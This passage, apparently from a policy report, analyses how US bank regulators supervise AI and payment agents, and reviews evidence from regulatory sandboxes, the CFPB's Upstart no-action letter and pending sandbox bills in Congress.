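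Suppose the simple agent pays a supplier whenever an invoice matches a purchase order. Under the first pillar, the bank might allow it to pay only approved suppliers, from one account, up to $10,000 at a time. A wrong payment can be hard to recover, so the bank would put the agent in a high tier. It might require an employee to approve each payment (what the OCC calls a human "in the loop") or to watch the payments and step in when necessary (a human "on the loop"). A named manager would be accountable for the agent. Staff would practise switching it off and paying by hand, and testers would send it forged invoices to see whether it paid them.

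The drafting model might be far more advanced, but an employee reads its memo before anyone acts on it. A false figure could still mislead that employee, so the bank would want some checks, though fewer than for the agent.

SR 26-2 would not cover the drafting model, because it is generative, or the payment agent, because it is agentic. The payment agent might not count as a model anyway, since it follows fixed rules. The November framework improves on this by directing examiners to the payment agent, a simple program that can move money.

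A model's tier is appropriate only while the facts used to assign it remain true. If employees start pasting the drafting model's text into letters to customers, the low tier no longer fits, and this is the kind of misuse SR 11-7 warned about. Human approval can also become a formality. An employee who must approve 400 payments a day, at one minute each, has nearly seven hours of checking to do and will probably start to skim. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a human on the loop needs the "practical ability to intervene", so an examiner should ask how often the person has stopped an action.

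According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the OCC regards some principles of model risk management as instructive but would adapt how often and how independently systems are checked when their answers vary or their suppliers keep changing them.

The OCC says the framework creates no expectations for banks. Almost everything in it is something banks "may" or "could" do, and it sets few firm thresholds. Banks will probably still read it as a list of what examiners will ask. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, noted that banks typically comply closely with such guidance although it doesn't bind them. They did so with SR 11-7. The difference now is that a bank that declines to follow the framework can cite the OCC's own statement that it creates no expectations.

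### Who is left out, and who objects

The framework is for the OCC's examiners, but most US banks have state charters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of the country's banks. In September 2026 the state agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook of questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers that examiners may use. *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the playbook is also meant for financial technology companies. Many of these institutions are far below the $30 billion at which federal agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most, so the playbook may be more useful to them than that guidance. The 79% is a share of the number of banks, not of their assets, and several of the largest banks have national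 charters.

Credit unions have a larger gap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in May 2025 that financial regulators mostly oversaw AI through existing laws, guidance and examinations. It found that the National Credit Union Administration's guidance on model risk lacked detail and covered too few kinds of model, and recommended that the agency broaden it. The agency also has no power to examine the technology companies that serve credit unions, which matters because small institutions tend to buy their AI from outside companies. The GAO asked Congress in 2015 to consider granting that power, and repeated the request in the 2025 report. Less than a year after that report, the bank agencies narrowed their own guidance.

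State attorneys general also want Congress to act. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that they wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The OCC's framework, released six weeks later, partly addresses their complaint because it covers agents. But it is advice to one agency's staff, and the agency can withdraw it at any time.

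Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called on the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks. The OCC and FDIC had proposed one such policy in October 2025, which would reserve formal criticism mainly for practices that could cause material financial harm. They argued that examiners had spent too much effort on paperwork and process.

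Banks' experience with SR 11-7 gives that argument some force, but the argument applies less well to AI. Before an AI system fails, examiners can mostly check only process: who tested the system, what it is allowed to do and who can switch it off. If an examiner found that a bank had never tested its payment agent with forged invoices, that would be a serious weakness, but the examiner might struggle to show material harm until the bank had paid a forged invoice.

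## What have regulatory sandboxes shown, and what could they show about AI?

Regulatory sandboxes let firms test new products for a limited time, often under relaxed rules. They could give supervisors evidence they now lack about how an AI system behaves with real customers before a bank uses it widely. The Task Force mentioned sandboxes twice in its finance chapter, on pages 228 and 237, and asked Congress to "consider the merits" of them. It cited no existing sandbox, although Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan had counted 57 countries with one in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (2022).

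The Task Force described sandboxes, unusually, as regulators experimenting with AI. Read literally, this means an agency would try out AI for its own work. For example, it might run a fraud-detection model on old bank records to see whether the model finds violations that examiners missed. This would put no customers at risk and require no rule waivers, and the agency's staff would learn how the technology fails. Gorfine, who once ran the innovation office at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, told the House subcommittee in September 2025 that regulators can police digital markets properly only if they adopt such technologies themselves.

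In most sandboxes, though, a company tests its product on the public while the regulator watches. Almost all the evidence concerns tests of this kind, and so do the main sandbox bills in Congress.

### How the UK scheme works

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first regulatory sandbox in November 2015 and admitted its first firms a year later. Firms originally entered in groups of about 25, with two six-month test periods a year, but since August 2021 they have been able to apply at any time. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes four steps: application, selection, testing and exit.

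Suppose a start-up has written software that moves customers' spare cash to whichever savings account pays the most interest. In its sandbox application, it has to show that the product is a genuine innovation that would benefit UK consumers, and that it needs the regulator's help. It also needs a test plan that defines success, and safeguards that include a way to compensate customers if something goes wrong.

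If the FCA selects the start-up, it assigns a case officer, who helps to design the test and explains which rules apply. The start-up then receives a restricted authorisation, which is a licence to serve a limited set of customers. It might serve 500 people and move no more than £1,000 for each. It reports to the FCA regularly, and after six months it submits a final report and leaves the scheme. It can then apply for a full licence, agree with the FCA that it doesn't need one, or rethink the business. The scheme mainly provides a restricted licence and a regulator's advice, rather than exemption from the law.

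In 2025 the FCA added two schemes for AI. The Supercharged Sandbox, run with the chipmaker Nvidia, gives firms computing power and data for early experiments. In AI Live Testing, firms ready to use a system with real customers work with FCA staff on how to check it. The first firms started in late 2025, so it is too early to follow them for two years, as Cornelli and colleagues did with firms in the original sandbox.

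### What the UK evidence measures

Cornelli and colleagues asked whether the sandbox helped firms raise money. Because the FCA picks promising firms, which might have attracted investors anyway, they compared firms already in the sandbox with firms admitted later. Among 56 firms observed between 2014 and mid-2019, entry raised the capital a firm collected by about 15%, or roughly $700,000 at the average deal size. They then matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar ones that never took part, and found almost the same increase. In the final version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), they also reported that a firm's probability of raising any capital rose by 50%, and that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and to file patents.

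The 15% estimate depends partly on the unit used for the amounts raised. Firms raise nothing in many quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. When a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, this measure rises by 0.69 if the amounts are in millions of dollars, but by 13.8 if they are in dollars. Other statistical methods that can handle zeros gave similar results, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

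Funding rose most in the first two quarters after entry, and after a year the effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect was larger for small and young firms, about which investors know least, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors. Cornelli and colleagues concluded that acceptance works as a certificate of quality. But firms are accepted before their tests end, so much of the early money must have been a response to the FCA's decision to admit them, not to their test results. Advice seems to have mattered too, since firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less.

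None of this shows whether customers were better off. The researchers said it was too soon to measure effects on consumers or financial stability, and they did not examine what the FCA learned or whether it changed any rule as a result. Hellmann and his co-authors found benefits beyond the participating firms, but that is also evidence about the industry's growth. The European Union plans to use sandboxes for AI too, and Dardykina (2025), in *Is There Enough Sand in the Sandbox?*, complains that there has "never been a genuine effort to evaluate their effectiveness" in the EU.

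### The Upstart letter

The CFPB ran a longer experiment with AI in lending, using a different legal tool. In September 2017 it issued its first no-action letter to Upstart, whose online platform assesses applicants for personal loans and sets their interest rates. In the letter, CFPB staff said they had no present intention of acting against the company over a specified matter. Upstart's model used education and employment history as well as credit scores. Education and employment data can help people with short credit histories, but they can also stand in for race or sex, which could make the model discriminatory under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

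The letter covered only that statute. It ran for three years and was renewable, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Issues First No-Action Letter To Marketplace Lender*. In return, the CFPB required Upstart to report on the applications it received, how it decided them and how it would limit the risk to consumers. Upstart also agreed to a model risk management plan, so a technology company took on some of the practices that SR 11-7 set out for banks.

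Under the plan, Upstart compared its model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional credit data and no machine learning. After 22 months the agency published highlights in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. If the traditional model approved 1,000 people at an average rate of 20%, Upstart's would approve 1,270 at 16.8%. Approvals roughly doubled for people with FICO scores from 620 to 660 and rose by 32% for applicants under 25. They rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested, and Upstart reported no disparities that called for further analysis under the plan.

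These results are encouraging, but Upstart ran the simulations itself and the CFPB did not replicate them. The comparison also could not separate the effect of the unusual data from that of machine learning. A lender can always approve more people by accepting more risk, and the published highlights contained no default rates, so readers can't tell whether the additional borrowers repaid.

The CFPB had stated that it was not endorsing Upstart. But Upstart's announcement began its list of results with "According to the CFPB", which made the company's figures sound like the regulator's findings.

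The CFPB issued a second letter in November 2020, again for three years. This one also covered unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and it required Upstart to give notice before making significant changes to the model. On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add many new variables, and the CFPB asked for more time to review them. Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022) explains that Upstart wanted to update the model quickly because the economy was changing, so it asked to end the letter early. The CFPB ended it on 8 June.

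By then the arrangement had lasted nearly five years, and in 2021 alone Upstart's partner banks had made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion. Yet the agency wrote in its order that it "has not performed the analysis necessary to conclude" whether the model broke the anti-discrimination law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no action letter* (2022). It added that responsible monitoring would take more time and resources, and conceded that this would keep Upstart from making quick decisions.

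That conflict is likely to be worse with today's AI. Upstart could choose when to change its own model, but a bank testing a supplier's model often can't control when that model changes. If the model changed during a test, the regulator would need staff who could judge whether the earlier results still counted.

The CFPB had already called its no-action and sandbox programmes ineffective in May 2022. Soon after the Upstart order, it also terminated a sandbox approval for Payactiv, which lets workers get their wages before payday. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022) notes that 96 organisations and individuals had criticised the approval in a letter the previous October.

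### Objections to sandboxes

Consumer groups object most to relaxing the rules. They argue that companies can develop AI while obeying existing law, so Congress need not create exemptions. Supporters answer that firms often cannot tell how a rule applies to a new product, and that a firm that fears punishment will either not test the product or test it where no regulator can see. This answer is more convincing for a sandbox like the UK's, where the firm must have a way to compensate customers, than for a promise not to enforce the law. The Upstart letter left borrowers free to sue, but rejected applicants can rarely detect discrimination without the regulator's help.

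Other critics worry about which firms get in. Hester Peirce, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2018 that regulators who host a sandbox could become gatekeepers and slow innovation. A *Financial Times* article the same year argued that sandboxes give an advantage to the start-ups that regulators accept. The UK funding study, usually taken as good news for sandboxes, also supports this complaint. If investors reward admission itself, a rejected competitor with an equally good product loses out. Regulators could reduce the unfairness by publishing test results, so that other firms benefit from them, and by admitting every firm that meets the criteria.

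The size of the tests is a harder problem, especially for lending. Suppose a sandbox lender receives 500 applications, 100 of them from a minority group. Its model approves 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.055,

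or 5.5 percentage points. A conventional statistical test needs a gap of about 11 points before it rules out chance, so it would miss this 10-point gap more than half the time. With 5,000 applications in the same proportions, the standard error falls to 1.7 points and the test would almost certainly detect the gap. But by then the lender would have treated many more people unfairly. A test small enough to limit the harm may be too small to reveal it, and Upstart's was large enough to be informative but no longer contained.

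Size matters less when testers are looking for a flaw they can provoke. If a bank wants to know whether its payment agent can be fooled, testers can send it 50 forged invoices in an afternoon, and one successful forgery is enough to prove the weakness. They can use dummy accounts and need no customers. A sandbox with real customers is most useful for studying what testers can't easily reproduce in a laboratory, such as whether employees still read the payments they approve once three months have passed, or what customers ask a chatbot when they are frightened of losing their homes.

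No single firm's test can show what happens when many banks rely on the same model. A regulator could get a partial answer by running several firms' systems against one another in a simulated market. This would be closer to the Task Force's idea of regulators doing the experimenting than to the original UK sandbox, which was designed to test firms' products separately.

### Where Congress stands

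The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, H.R. 4801, would create sandboxes for AI test projects at the federal financial regulators, going well beyond considering their merits. Hill introduced it in 2025, and the House Financial Services Committee listed four sponsors in each chamber, split evenly between the parties. Mass Insider (2026) describes the bill's main goal as letting financial institutions test AI "without immediate fear of enforcement actions".

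The committee approved an amended version on 13 May 2026. The vote was 33 to 19, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker. The tracker also records a 52–0 vote for a bill on financial crimes committed with AI. Members of both parties evidently agree more easily on fighting fraud than on relaxing enforcement. The committee sent the sandbox bill to the full House on 24 June, according to the official record of the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026).

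By August the idea was also in a much larger bill, the Senate's CLARITY Act, which is mainly about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies but contained provisions for "AI Innovation Labs". PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reported that 78 civil rights, labour, consumer and technology groups wrote to Senate leaders on 3 August asking them to remove the labs. Attaching the labs to a cryptocurrency bill gives them a better chance of passing, but senators may then spend little time on how the tests would work.

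The House has also considered a resolution on AI in finance and housing, which would express an opinion without changing the law. The December 2025 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) calls sandboxes "an important policy tool" in its preamble, but none of its ten operative clauses mentions them. One clause directs the Financial Services Committee to ensure that regulators enforce existing laws, including those against discrimination. A member introduced the resolution as H.Res. 1007 in January 2026. An amendment drafted that month called for a "pro-consumer, pro-investor, and pro-innovation culture", which the December draft had described only as "dynamic, pro-innovation".

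At the September 2025 hearing, Gorfine complained that examiners block AI at banks through "vague and endless inquiries". He asked Congress to give regulators' innovation offices a permanent basis in law. Such an office can answer a firm's questions about the rules without suspending any of them, which would reduce some of the uncertainty that sandboxes are supposed to address.

The broadest proposal is the SANDBOX Act, introduced the same month by Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. It would let companies in any industry apply through the White House's science office to have federal rules waived or modified while they test AI. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still campaigning against the bill. Its report, *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, calls the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad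 federal deregulation". The bill fits poorly with the Task Force's preference for sector regulators, because it would give a White House office with no bank examiners a role in deciding which banking rules a company may set aside.
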